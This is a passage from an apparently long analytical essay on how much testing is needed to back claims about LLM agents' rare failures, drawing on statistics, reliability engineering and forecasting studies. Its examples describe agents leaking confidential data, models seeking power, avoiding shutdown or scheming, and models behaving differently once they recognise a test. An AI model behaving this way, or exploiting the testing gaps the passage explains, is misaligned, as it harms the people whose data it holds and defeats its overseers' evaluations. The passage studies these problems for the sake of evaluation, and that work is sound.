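Agarwal's illustration is less convincing. The inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, and a system outputs 1 for every input above its threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave differently only on a narrow band of inputs between them, so a tester who tries only inputs outside the band cannot tell them apart. But a tester who knows the standard would try the input 0.05, and the output would show whether the system is aligned unless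 its threshold is exactly 0.05. Agarwal's lower bound on how many aligned systems a tester must reject avoids this problem by letting the boundary between aligned and misaligned fall wherever the tester did not look. Alignment in this example is also a rate, since it means giving the right output on at least 95% of inputs. Testing around 2,000 random inputs would distinguish 0.04 from 0.06 at least 95% of the time.

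An experiment in the same preprint shows that a property can sometimes be verified for infinitely many inputs without testing each one. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to keep its output above 0.5 throughout a square region. A method that computes bounds on the output from the network's weights then certified this property for boxes covering up to 49% of the region, but was inconclusive for larger boxes. The network is far smaller than an LLM, so the result is only a proof of principle.

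Spelda and Stritecky also show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can even approximate the worst-case number of mistakes a model will make before reaching a safe response. They see some benefit in this, since attackers face the same uncertainty. Evaluators can still run the model and count its mistakes, even if they cannot calculate the worst case in advance.

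Agarwal says explicitly that none of these results rules out a rate claim. A tester who gives up perfect soundness, accepting a small probability of passing a misaligned system, can get statistical assurance from a finite number of tests. Agarwal says all current alignment evaluation is of this type. One of the preprint's examples is OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. That is an average claim about a particular set of prompts, and no theorem about unbounded domains contradicts it. Agarwal adds that the practical difficulty is the lack of a true measure of alignment against which testers can check their scores.

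However, a measured rate applies only to situations that the tester could have drawn. Arvan points out that no LLM has ever had power over humanity, for instance through control of critical infrastructure, so no test has shown how one behaves with it. Evaluators can simulate such a situation, but they cannot sample it from real use because no record of real use includes it. A million random tasks from the office agent's inbox could show that the agent leaks in fewer than one task in 100,000, but we would still know almost nothing about how the same model would behave in charge of a power grid.

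## How many tests would be needed if situations could be drawn at random from real use?

Suppose the firm with the office agent can draw test tasks independently and at random from the work the agent will really do, and has a perfect judge that spots every failure. No evaluator is in this position, but it is a good place to start because the arithmetic is simple and evaluators with worse sampling or judging will usually need more runs.

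### What a clean record shows

Let $p$ be the probability that a random task ends in a leak. The probability that $n$ tasks in a row end without one is $(1-p)^n$. An evaluator who sees no leak in $n$ runs can reject any $p$ so high that a record this clean would have had less than a 5% chance. The largest $p$ that survives solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so her 95% upper limit is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

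The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the limit is about 1%. Turning the formula round gives the number of clean runs that a rate claim requires:

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Failures the claim still allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 10,000 |
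| Below 1 in a million | about 3 million | 1,000 |

At a dollar a run, the tests in the last row would cost three million dollars, which a large developer can afford. An agent that barely met that standard could still leak a thousand times in a billion tasks.

The 95% means that an agent whose true rate is exactly at the limit would pass about one time in 20. It does not mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on what the evaluator believed before the test.

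An agent whose leak rate is below the limit can still fail the test. If its true rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing all the runs without a leak. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. The evaluator can instead use a plan that tolerates some leaks, but it requires more runs. Tolerating one leak takes about 4.7 divided by the limit, or roughly 4,700 runs for a rate below 1 in 1,000, and tolerating two takes about 6,300. The evaluator has to choose the plan in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if she keeps testing until the results look good.

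Claims about averages need far fewer tests. Suppose the vendor is right that the new version handles confidential data correctly in 98% of tasks, against 95% for last year's. Testing each version on about 600 random tasks would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Universal claims need the most tests, since no finite number can show that a failure rate is zero. If the agent mails out the payroll once in 20,000 tasks, an evaluator needs about 60,000 random tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

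### Why the size of the space drops out

The formula does not include the number of possible situations. A random task has the same probability $p$ of ending in a leak whether the office can produce a hundred situations or ten billion. If we split one situation into a thousand variants that together come up as often and go wrong as often as the original did, neither $p$ nor the number of runs needed changes.

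This partly answers the worry that there are too many possible situations to test. Three million random tasks support a limit of one in a million even if they cover only a tiny fraction of those situations.

However, the limit applies to the whole mix of use, not to each customer. Suppose one customer accounts for one task in two million, and the agent leaks in every task it does for that customer. Those leaks add only one in two million to the overall rate, which is well below the limit. The vendor's claim is still true, but it is useless to that customer. An evaluator who wants the same assurance for each of 50 kinds of customer has to run the test 50 times, so the amount of testing depends on how many situations she wants to make separate claims about.

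### Repeated runs are not new situations

Evaluators seldom have thousands of separate situations. Building a realistic simulated office takes work, but running an agent in it again is easy, so an evaluator might build 100 situations and run the agent 100 times in each. The resulting 10,000 runs would not be 10,000 independent draws.

How much they are worth depends on how alike runs in the same situation are. Let $k$ be the number of situations, $m$ the number of runs in each, and $r$ the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same situation. If every situation is equally risky, $r$ is 0. If each situation either always ends in a leak or never does, $r$ is 1. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise average, is

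$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

The denominator comes from the pairs. Each run shares its situation with $m-1$ others, and each of those adds $r$ to the variance that the run would contribute on its own. With 100 situations, 100 runs in each and $r = 0.5$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{10{,}000}{1 + 99 \times 0.5} \approx 198.$$

Ten runs in each situation would have given about 182, so the last 9,000 runs add the equivalent of only 16. Even unlimited runs would only bring the total to 200. If the tester had instead run 10,000 different situations once each, the total would have been 10,000.

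Putting 198 into the 3/n rule gives a limit of about 1.5%, compared with 0.03% for 10,000 independent clean runs. The 1.5% is a rough guide, because the formula that gave 198 describes the precision of an average and is of little use for calculating the exact odds of a perfectly clean record. If no run fails, the tester also cannot estimate $r$ from her results, because all the outcomes are the same. She has to use a value from similar tests or assume the worst case, $r = 1$, where her 10,000 runs count as only 100 independent runs and the limit is about 3%.

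If an LLM writes 10,000 office situations from a single template, they may also be so similar that they provide only as much information as a few hundred independent situations.

### Changing use and imperfect judges

A random sample of this year's tasks supports a claim about next year's only if the mix of tasks stays the same. Suppose an agent leaks only when the inbox contains a hostile email, and then in one task in ten. If one task in a million involves such an email, the agent leaks once in ten million tasks and will probably pass a test of three million tasks. Then attackers find out, and hostile emails turn up in one task in 1,000. The agent hasn't changed, but it now leaks once in 10,000 tasks, a hundred times the one-in-a-million limit that the test supported.

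In software engineering, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another, because nobody could measure how much more demanding the new environment was.

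If the judge misses one failure in five at random, the limit rises from 3/n to 3.75/n, and a quarter more runs will bring it back down. But judges tend to miss the same kinds of failure repeatedly. A judge who believes an agent's own reports will overlook every case in which the agent wrongly reports success, and no number of extra runs will fix that. False alarms do less harm because someone can check them. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000, then 300,000 tasks will produce about 300 false alarms, few enough for someone to read them all.

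In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their earlier article and note that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The reliability of the simulation and of the program that checks the results then became a bigger source of doubt than the number of tests. Evaluators of LLM agents are probably in much the same position, because they can run a million tests more easily than they can judge a million results correctly.

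### Self-driving cars and aircraft software

Researchers in two other fields, one of them automated driving, have done this arithmetic for failures that can kill people. In 2013 American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far automated cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher. By the 3/n rule, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

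That is the easiest version of the question. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles. If they really were 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it, which would take the same hundred cars around 500 years. If they were only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles.

Showing that an agent is safer than a person takes many tests for the same reason. Suppose an office's staff leak confidential material in one task in 100,000 and the agent leaks 20% less often. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing this would take about 12 million tasks, whereas 300,000 tasks without a leak would show that the agent's rate is below one in 100,000.

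Testing for less severe failures is feasible. Kalra and Paddock found that 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, would be enough to show that automated cars match human drivers on that measure. They still conclude that test driving alone cannot establish the safety of automated cars before release, and they recommend adding simulations, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot projects, with regulations that change as evidence comes in.

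Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or about one in $10^{10}$ hours. Observing a single failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

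Their argument depends on the speed of testing as well as on the failure rate. A flight-control computer takes in ten or more inputs a second, so a tester can hardly go faster than the aircraft does. For a system that receives one input a month and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, they calculated that the million years would fall to 16 days. They set this case aside because such a system would not usually count as real-time, but an office agent can also, to some extent, be tested faster than it is used. It gets a few hundred tasks a day, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Time is therefore less of an obstacle for agents than for aircraft, at least until the tasks take days.

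Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what somebody should believe after a clean test. Take an observer who starts out with no idea of the failure rate, in a sense that they define mathematically. After $t_0$ hours without failure, her probability that the next $t$ hours will also be free of failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

She should therefore give even odds that the system will run without failure for as long again as it already has. The same formula works for tasks. After three million tasks without a failure, she would give even odds on another three million, but only about a 0.3% chance of a billion more. If she is confident about the billion, most of that confidence must come from something other than the test. They discuss other sources, such as a record of similar products or mathematical proof, and think that such evidence helps but usually falls far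 short of the strictest requirements.

Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system, with the average time to the next failure estimated with a statistical model. The estimate was 289 units after 40 failures, each followed by a repair. After 130 failures it had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054 units, while total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. Testing reveals frequent faults early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out takes another long run without failures. This must be at least as serious for LLMs, because retraining a model to stop one kind of leak may alter how it behaves in other tasks.

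When a monitoring program checks an agent for leaks, their failure rates can be multiplied only if the monitor catches the agent's leaks at least as reliably as those in its own test. If it does, an agent that leaks in one task in 1,000 and a monitor that misses one leak in 1,000 would together let through at most one leak in a million tasks, and a few thousand tests of each would seem to be enough. But an email clever enough to fool the agent may well fool the monitor too. In an experiment discussed by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the programmers never influence one another, because some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely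 to make another fail.

None of these authors set a fixed limit on what testing can show. Readers often credit Littlewood and Strigini with a limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, but in 2011 the two denied having proposed one. The limit depends on the system, the budget and what else is known about similar systems.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

The 3/n rule ignores how likely a failure was in each run that ended well. Two such runs count the same even if the agent had a negligible chance of leaking in one and a 10% chance in the other. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to recover these probabilities and use them to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the models they tested.

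Their basic quantity is the elicitation probability of a query, which is the probability that the model's response to that query shows a given behaviour. If a model refuses a request for dangerous instructions 999 times in 1,000 and gives the instructions once, the request's elicitation probability is about 0.001. An evaluator can estimate this by running the same query many times, even though repeated runs in one situation add little to the effective sample. If the behaviour is producing one specific sentence, she can instead calculate the probability in a single pass by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token in the sentence.

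Most queries have tiny elicitation probabilities, and much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches, which is roughly the highest to expect in a deployment of $n$ queries. A test with 1,000 queries gives a direct estimate of $Q(100)$ and a rough one of $Q(1{,}000)$, but it is too small to estimate $Q(100{,}000)$ directly.

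To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability $q$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log q),$$

which is higher for riskier queries. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the worst flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type known as Gumbel. For that type, if $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, its logarithm is close to a straight line at high scores:

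$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ and solving for the score gives the forecast,

$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a},$$

and reversing the first formula turns this back into a probability.

The straight line means that each time $n$ grows tenfold, the logarithm of $Q(n)$ shrinks by the same factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. Each tenfold increase then halves the exponent, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for 10,000 queries and $10^{-1}$ for 100,000. An evaluator who ran the 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have seen no failure, yet the forecast is that a deployment of 100,000 queries will contain one that brings out the behaviour one time in ten.

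A deployment can also be likely to fail even if no single query is likely to cause a failure. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this aggregate risk, by drawing elicitation probabilities at random from the measured values and the extrapolated tail.

### How accurate the forecasts were

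In the main experiment, an LLM wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from subsets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across the whole range of sizes, 72% were.

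The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which is larger than those percentages suggest. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by an average factor of at least about 3,000. In most of these misses, the forecast and actual probabilities were probably both tiny, since forecasts differed from actual probabilities by less than 0.02 on average. The method still did better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores, a simpler method with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were also too low, and so falsely reassuring, less often (34% of the time, against 72%).

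In another experiment, the deployments differed in their system prompts, which is closer to how an agent's situations vary. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that set a model up as an assistant in sales, medicine and other fields, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. They warn that a model's multiple-choice answers might not reflect what it does with more open-ended prompts, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young would object to the experiment on similar grounds.

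Both experiments relied on probabilities that Jones and colleagues could compute directly. They also ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The office agent would need many repeated runs, because it acts over 30 steps and can leak a file in countless ways. By the 3/n rule, showing that a single situation's elicitation probability is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs. Doing that for 1,000 situations takes 30 million runs, ten times as many as the last row of the table above. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that are clearly not among the riskiest, which would avoid most of these runs. Even so, their method reduces the number of situations needed more reliably than it reduces the number of runs.

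Several later papers try to make these estimates more efficient. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates each query's elicitation probability more efficiently, then uses extreme value theory to predict the risk from queries outside the test. It used 309 harmful requests, each in 25 wordings, and randomly assigned 30% of the data to the test and 70% to a simulated deployment. If the split was by wording, as the description suggests, nearly every request appeared in both sets, so the result mostly shows how well the method predicts risk from new wordings of requests already tested. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also estimates the probabilities of individual rare events more precisely, and proposes using these estimates in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues.

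*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of a severe behaviour under an explicitly defined distribution of prompts, without access to the model's internals. It contrasts this with searching for the worst prompts, which can show how a model fails but not how probable the failure is. Defining the distribution explicitly makes the estimate reproducible, but the estimate applies to a real deployment only to the extent that the distribution matches what users type.

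*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) keeps the forecasting method fixed and fine-tunes agents so that their worst risk scores are easier to forecast from a small set of tasks. This could reduce the number of tests needed to support a rate claim, although the agents may still fail too often.

### When extrapolation breaks down

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source. They did not study what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt. They also tested forecasts over at most about three orders of magnitude, because checking them against billions of queries would have cost too much, and they suggest that reaching that scale takes only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, and in a related experiment their forecasts overestimated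 the risk by more the further they extrapolated.

*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that extrapolation methods use only the small part of any sample near the extreme. For Jones and colleagues, that part was ten queries. The paper also reports that weather models trained on past data perform worse on record-breaking weather than physics-based models do.

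For agents, the most important assumption is that risk builds up gradually, so the riskiest queries in a small test resemble the even riskier ones in a large deployment. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that ordinary software behaves like this. An engineer can load a bridge until it begins to bend, but software fails when particular events coincide, often with no measurable sign beforehand. LLMs may be better in this respect, since testers get some warning from a model that refuses a request 999 times in 1,000, and the forecasts' accuracy is evidence that such warnings are common.

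The payroll agent's probability of leaking is practically zero outside the rare combination of circumstances that sets it off. A test with 1,000 random tasks has about a 95% chance of missing that combination. If the test misses it, the ten highest scores will all come from harmless tasks, and the line through them will predict very little risk for a deployment of 100,000 tasks. In that deployment, the agent will mail out the payroll about five times.

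## What regularities in behaviour would let fewer situations suffice?

Forecasting rare failures from a small test works only if risk builds up gradually from one situation to the next. Other regularities would let an evaluator draw conclusions about situations she hasn't tested. A few braking tests suffice for a car, for example, because engineers know how stopping distance depends on speed. Similarly, she might know how the office agent responds to particular pressures, that its failures never depend on more than a few factors at once, that it has a stable trait, or how it works inside. Each would reduce the number of tests needed, but they support different claims, and she needs evidence that the regularity exists before relying on it.

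### A known response to causes

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that capabilities and propensities are dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. To measure its fragility, we find out how hard. To measure a propensity, they propose estimating

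$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta),$$

the probability of a behaviour $v$ given features of the context $\pi$ and properties of the system $\theta$. The evaluator keeps the system fixed, changes the context and records how the probability changes. For a capability, she changes how difficult the task is. For a propensity, she changes the incentives.

Their worked example is honesty under pressure. The behaviour is giving advice that the model is not supposed to give, and the context has three features: how strongly the user justifies the request on moral grounds, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether anything suggests that someone is monitoring the conversation. The evaluator defines levels for each feature before running the model, since otherwise "strong pressure" could come to mean whatever made the model fail. She then runs the model many times at each combination of levels. (It's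 an odd example, because a model that withholds forbidden advice is cautious or obedient rather than honest.)

The method can save a lot of testing. Suppose an evaluator rates time pressure on the office agent from 0, for ordinary work, to 10, for auditors threatening to walk out. The agent leaks a confidential file in 119 of 1,000 runs at level 8 and in 500 of 1,000 runs at level 10. The log-odds of a leak, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are therefore about −2 at level 8 and 0 at level 10, so they rise by 1 per level. If the same line continues down to level 0, the log-odds there are −10, or about one leak in 22,000 tasks. Chance variation in the two counts makes this estimate uncertain by a factor of about three either way. This takes 2,000 runs, whereas showing directly that the rate is below one in 22,000 would take 66,000 runs without a leak.

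However, the estimate holds only if the line is straight. If the agent also leaks in one ordinary task in 1,000 for a reason unrelated to pressure, such as confusing two similar names, the estimate is too low by a factor of about 22. At levels 8 and 10, one extra leak in 1,000 runs would be too small a difference for the evaluator to notice.

Voudouris and colleagues hope such curves will also predict behaviour in situations too dangerous to test, such as a model running a power grid, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. This requires finding features that the safe tests share with the dangerous situation, which they call the main scientific challenge. They also admit that no mature theory yet identifies which features of the context matter for AI dispositions, including which cues most strongly elicit deception. They compare the field to early thermometry,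 which made progress with mistaken theories of heat. The comparison is encouraging about the long run, but evaluators don't yet have a theory they can use.

Some researchers have started with educated guesses about the causes. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, work from the UK AI Security Institute, varied 12 factors independently, including whether the model's goals conflict with those of the humans, whether the model faces replacement, and the date. Multiplying the numbers of values gives about 7.4 million combinations. Their statistical model adds up a separate effect for each factor:

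$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12}).$$

This statistical model has only 42 free parameters for each LLM in each test environment. The dataset contains 628,653 runs from 23 LLMs in 11 environments, or about 2,500 per pairing on average. That is plenty to estimate 42 parameters, though it covers less than 0.04% of the combinations.

Goal conflicts usually had the effect Järviniemi and colleagues expected, while the effect of oversight was much less consistent. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents covertly pursue misaligned goals. They likewise found that an explicit long-term goal had the largest effect and that oversight did not push behaviour in a single direction. So an evaluator could probably extrapolate along some factors but not others. However, the LLMs hardly ever misbehaved in the first versions of Järviniemi and colleagues'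 environments, so the team changed the environments until misbehaviour appeared. They say it is unclear how well their results carry over to more natural settings.

A buyer who asks how often an agent handles the firm's usual work correctly wants a percentage, and a representative sample of that work would provide it. Voudouris and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that benchmark scores fail to measure propensities. They compare a benchmark score to dipping eight crude indicators into a cup of tea, getting five positive results and announcing that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. That criticism is fair if someone wants to predict behaviour under new pressures.

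The formula that adds up separate effects also fits the payroll agent poorly, because the agent leaks only when an urgent request, a forged address and an open payroll folder occur together.

### Few interacting factors

Combinatorial testing is a method from software engineering for finding such combinations. The tester lists the factors and their values, then builds a set of tests in which every combination of values of any two factors, or any three, appears at least once. Engineers call this set a covering array. With three yes-or-no factors, there are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

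| Test | Urgent request | Forged address | Payroll folder open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. The payroll agent would still pass all four tests, because none of them contains all three conditions.

In the earlier example of ten factors with ten values each, any two factors have 100 pairs of values. Each test can include only one of those pairs, so covering every pair takes at least 100 tests, and covering every triple takes at least 1,000. Real test sets are somewhat larger because the tests inevitably repeat some combinations. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) mentions a tool that covers all pairs for twenty factors with ten values each in 180 tests, and suggests that larger combinations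 may need up to two or three times the minimum number of tests.

These are small numbers next to the ten billion possible combinations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops tools for building covering arrays, explains why extra factors cost so little. According to NIST, the number of tests grows in proportion to

$$v^t \log n$$

for $n$ factors with $v$ values each and combinations of $t$ factors. Going from ten factors to twenty therefore takes only about 30% more tests, although it multiplies the number of possible combinations by ten billion. Extra values are expensive. Going from ten values per factor to twenty multiplies the tests for triples by eight.

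If urgency, the forged address and the open folder are each one of the ten values of their factors, a set of perhaps 2,000 tests that covers every three-way combination of values is certain to include the dangerous one. A random sample would need about 60,000 tasks for a 95% chance of including it. But the evaluator could not use the covering array's results to estimate how often the agent leaks, because the array gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones. The method is more useful for finding failures and supporting near-universal claims than for supporting claims about rates or averages.

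Finding no failures in testing supports a universal claim only if no failure requires more factors than the tests combined. For ordinary software, there is decent evidence about how many factors failures require. Kuhn and colleagues reviewed the existing studies and analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. In one of the studies, 109 medical device recalls had enough detail to identify what triggered the fault. Testing all pairs of conditions would have revealed 97% of these faults, and the most complicated one needed four conditions. For early versions of a web browser and a web server, more than 70% of the documented failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this tendency for failures to involve few factors the interaction rule, and recommends covering combinations of four to six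 factors for strong assurance. Covering only pairs is riskier, since Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that it could identify between 50% and 97% of faults, depending on the study.

These figures come from failures that somebody noticed and understood. The medical study excluded 233 of its 342 recalls because their descriptions lacked detail. Failures that require many conditions are probably harder to diagnose, so the figures may undercount them. NIST partly addresses this concern with several studies in which tests of four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing found. But this comparison is possible only for programs small enough to test exhaustively.

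We don't know whether the rule applies to LLMs. A programmer who writes "if the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2" may create a fault that appears only when both conditions hold, and programmers seldom write conditions with seven parts. An LLM's conditions come from training instead of a programmer, and they may be far more complicated. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that researchers have used combinatorial testing on neural networks to generate varied inputs, but not to model or predict how interactions affect behaviour.

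Research on explaining individual outputs offers some indirect evidence. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) hid different sets of words in one input at a time and recorded how the model's output changed. They then fitted a formula with terms for single words, pairs and larger groups. On two tasks, about 200 terms matched the accuracy of the full formula, although some inputs had hundreds of words. When a large group of words mattered, its smaller subgroups usually did too. For the most important groups, more than 80% of the subgroups with one word removed were also among the most important.

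If situational factors behaved like this, tests of pairs would usually give some warning of a dangerous triple, and the payroll agent, where they give none, would be unusual. But the second finding comes from 20 inputs each for a film review task and an image captioning task, using models much smaller than today's leading ones. The words in one message also differ from situational factors such as stakes, tools and history. And a formula that predicts most outputs well can miss rare ones, because missing an output that occurs for one input in 20,000 would hardly change its overall accuracy.

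LLM agents also break two assumptions that the method relies on. A conventional program with a fault usually fails every time the triggering conditions occur together, so one test of each combination is enough. If an agent leaks in only one run in ten under the dangerous combination, the evaluator needs 29 runs of that test for a 95% chance of seeing a leak. She doesn't know which test it is, so she needs to run all 2,000 tests 29 times, which makes 58,000 runs. Random sampling would still need about 600,000 runs for the same chance, roughly ten times as many, because only one random task in 200,000 would now end in a leak. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for software whose failures depend on sequences of events, and the office agent takes 30 steps to finish a job.

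The guarantee also depends on how the evaluator defines the factors. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) gives an example from testing models that answer questions about images. If the version of the image is one factor and the version of the text is another, covering all pairs means running every combination of the two. If the evaluator instead splits each version into the kind of alteration and its severity, a much smaller set of tests also covers "all pairs". A vendor who advertises complete pairwise coverage may therefore have tested many combinations or very few.

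### A stable trait

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with people. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, exaggerate their athletic results and pocket coins. A child who cheated in one setting was only slightly more likely to cheat in another, with correlations of around 0.2. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty depends mostly on the situation. In 1968 Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* that the same was true of personality in general, since correlations between behaviour in different situations seldom exceeded about 0.3.

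Low correlations between single situations are compatible with a very consistent average, however. Suppose an evaluator scores many models in $k$ situations, and the scores in any two situations have an average correlation of $r$ across the models. The reliability of the average score is its expected correlation with the average over another $k$ situations of the same sort. If every score has a variance of 1, the total over $k$ situations has a variance of $k + k(k-1)r$, and two separate totals have a covariance of $k^2 r$. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

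$$\text{reliability} = \frac{k^2 r}{k + k(k-1)r} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

With 36 situations and $r = 0.2$, the reliability is $7.2/8 = 0.9$. A correlation of 0.2 between single situations looks discouraging, yet 36 of them are enough to rank the models nearly the same way as another 36 would. With $r = 0.5$, it would take only nine situations, and with $r = 0.05$ it would take 171. (In the previous section, a high correlation between repeated runs was bad, because the runs told the evaluator little that was new. Here it is good, because it means that the models differ in something general.)

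Seymour Epstein made this case against Mischel in 1979. He showed that averaging over more occasions increases reliability for several kinds of behaviour. But his results concerned stability over time, and a person who behaves the same way every Monday at work can behave quite differently at home. Pooling situations also yields a general trait only if the situations have something in common.

For an average claim, this is very good news. If an office agent's care with confidential files is a trait of this kind, a few dozen varied situations could support the claim that one model is more careful than another. But the same 36 situations reveal much less about any particular new situation. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between the average over $k$ situations and the score in one new situation is

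$$\frac{kr}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)r}}.$$

For 36 situations and $r = 0.2$, this correlation is about 0.42, so the average accounts for only 18% of the variation between models in the new situation. Using infinitely many situations would raise the correlation only to 0.45. Even an evaluator who knew a model's average exactly could therefore predict poorly what it would do in a particular situation, such as one where an address is one letter off.

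She would learn even less about rare, severe failures. If the agent doesn't leak in any of 36 random tasks, the 95% upper limit on its leak rate is still about 8%. The payroll agent's dangerous combination comes up once in 20,000 tasks, so the chance that those 36 tasks include it is about 0.2%. The payroll agent could therefore score better than its clumsy but far less harmful rival, even if the score is highly reliable. Making the average more reliable doesn't address Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's point about strong deviations.

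A trait score could help predict severe failures if models that score well in ordinary situations also fail less in extreme ones. Evaluators would have to establish that correlation separately, using data from models that have failed in extreme situations. Reliability also doesn't show that a score measures the intended trait. If a model recognises all 36 tests as tests, its score may be very reliable but reflect only how it behaves when it knows it is being tested.

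Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also treat a propensity as a trait, represented by a single number $\theta$, but they use it to predict success on individual tasks. Before the tested models attempt a task, an LLM reads it and estimates the band of $\theta$ in which a model would succeed. That band and a model's own $\theta$ together give the model's probability of success on a task that nobody has run. They used easy questions because other influences tend to obscure the propensity on typical benchmarks. This suggests that a propensity may be harder to detect in ordinary office work, where $r$ could be low and more situations would then be needed.

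Mischel later took a position between his early work and his critics'. In 1995 he and Yuichi Shoda argued that people have stable patterns of the form "if this happens, then she does that". Two children at a summer camp might be equally aggressive on average, but one lashes out when other children tease him and the other when adults tell him off. Someone who knows these patterns can predict much more than someone who knows only the average. The patterns are close to the response curve that Voudouris and colleagues want to measure in models. Measuring them takes more situations than measuring an average, since the tester needs several of each kind, but the tester can then also predict behaviour when the mix of situations changes.

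### Knowledge of how the model works

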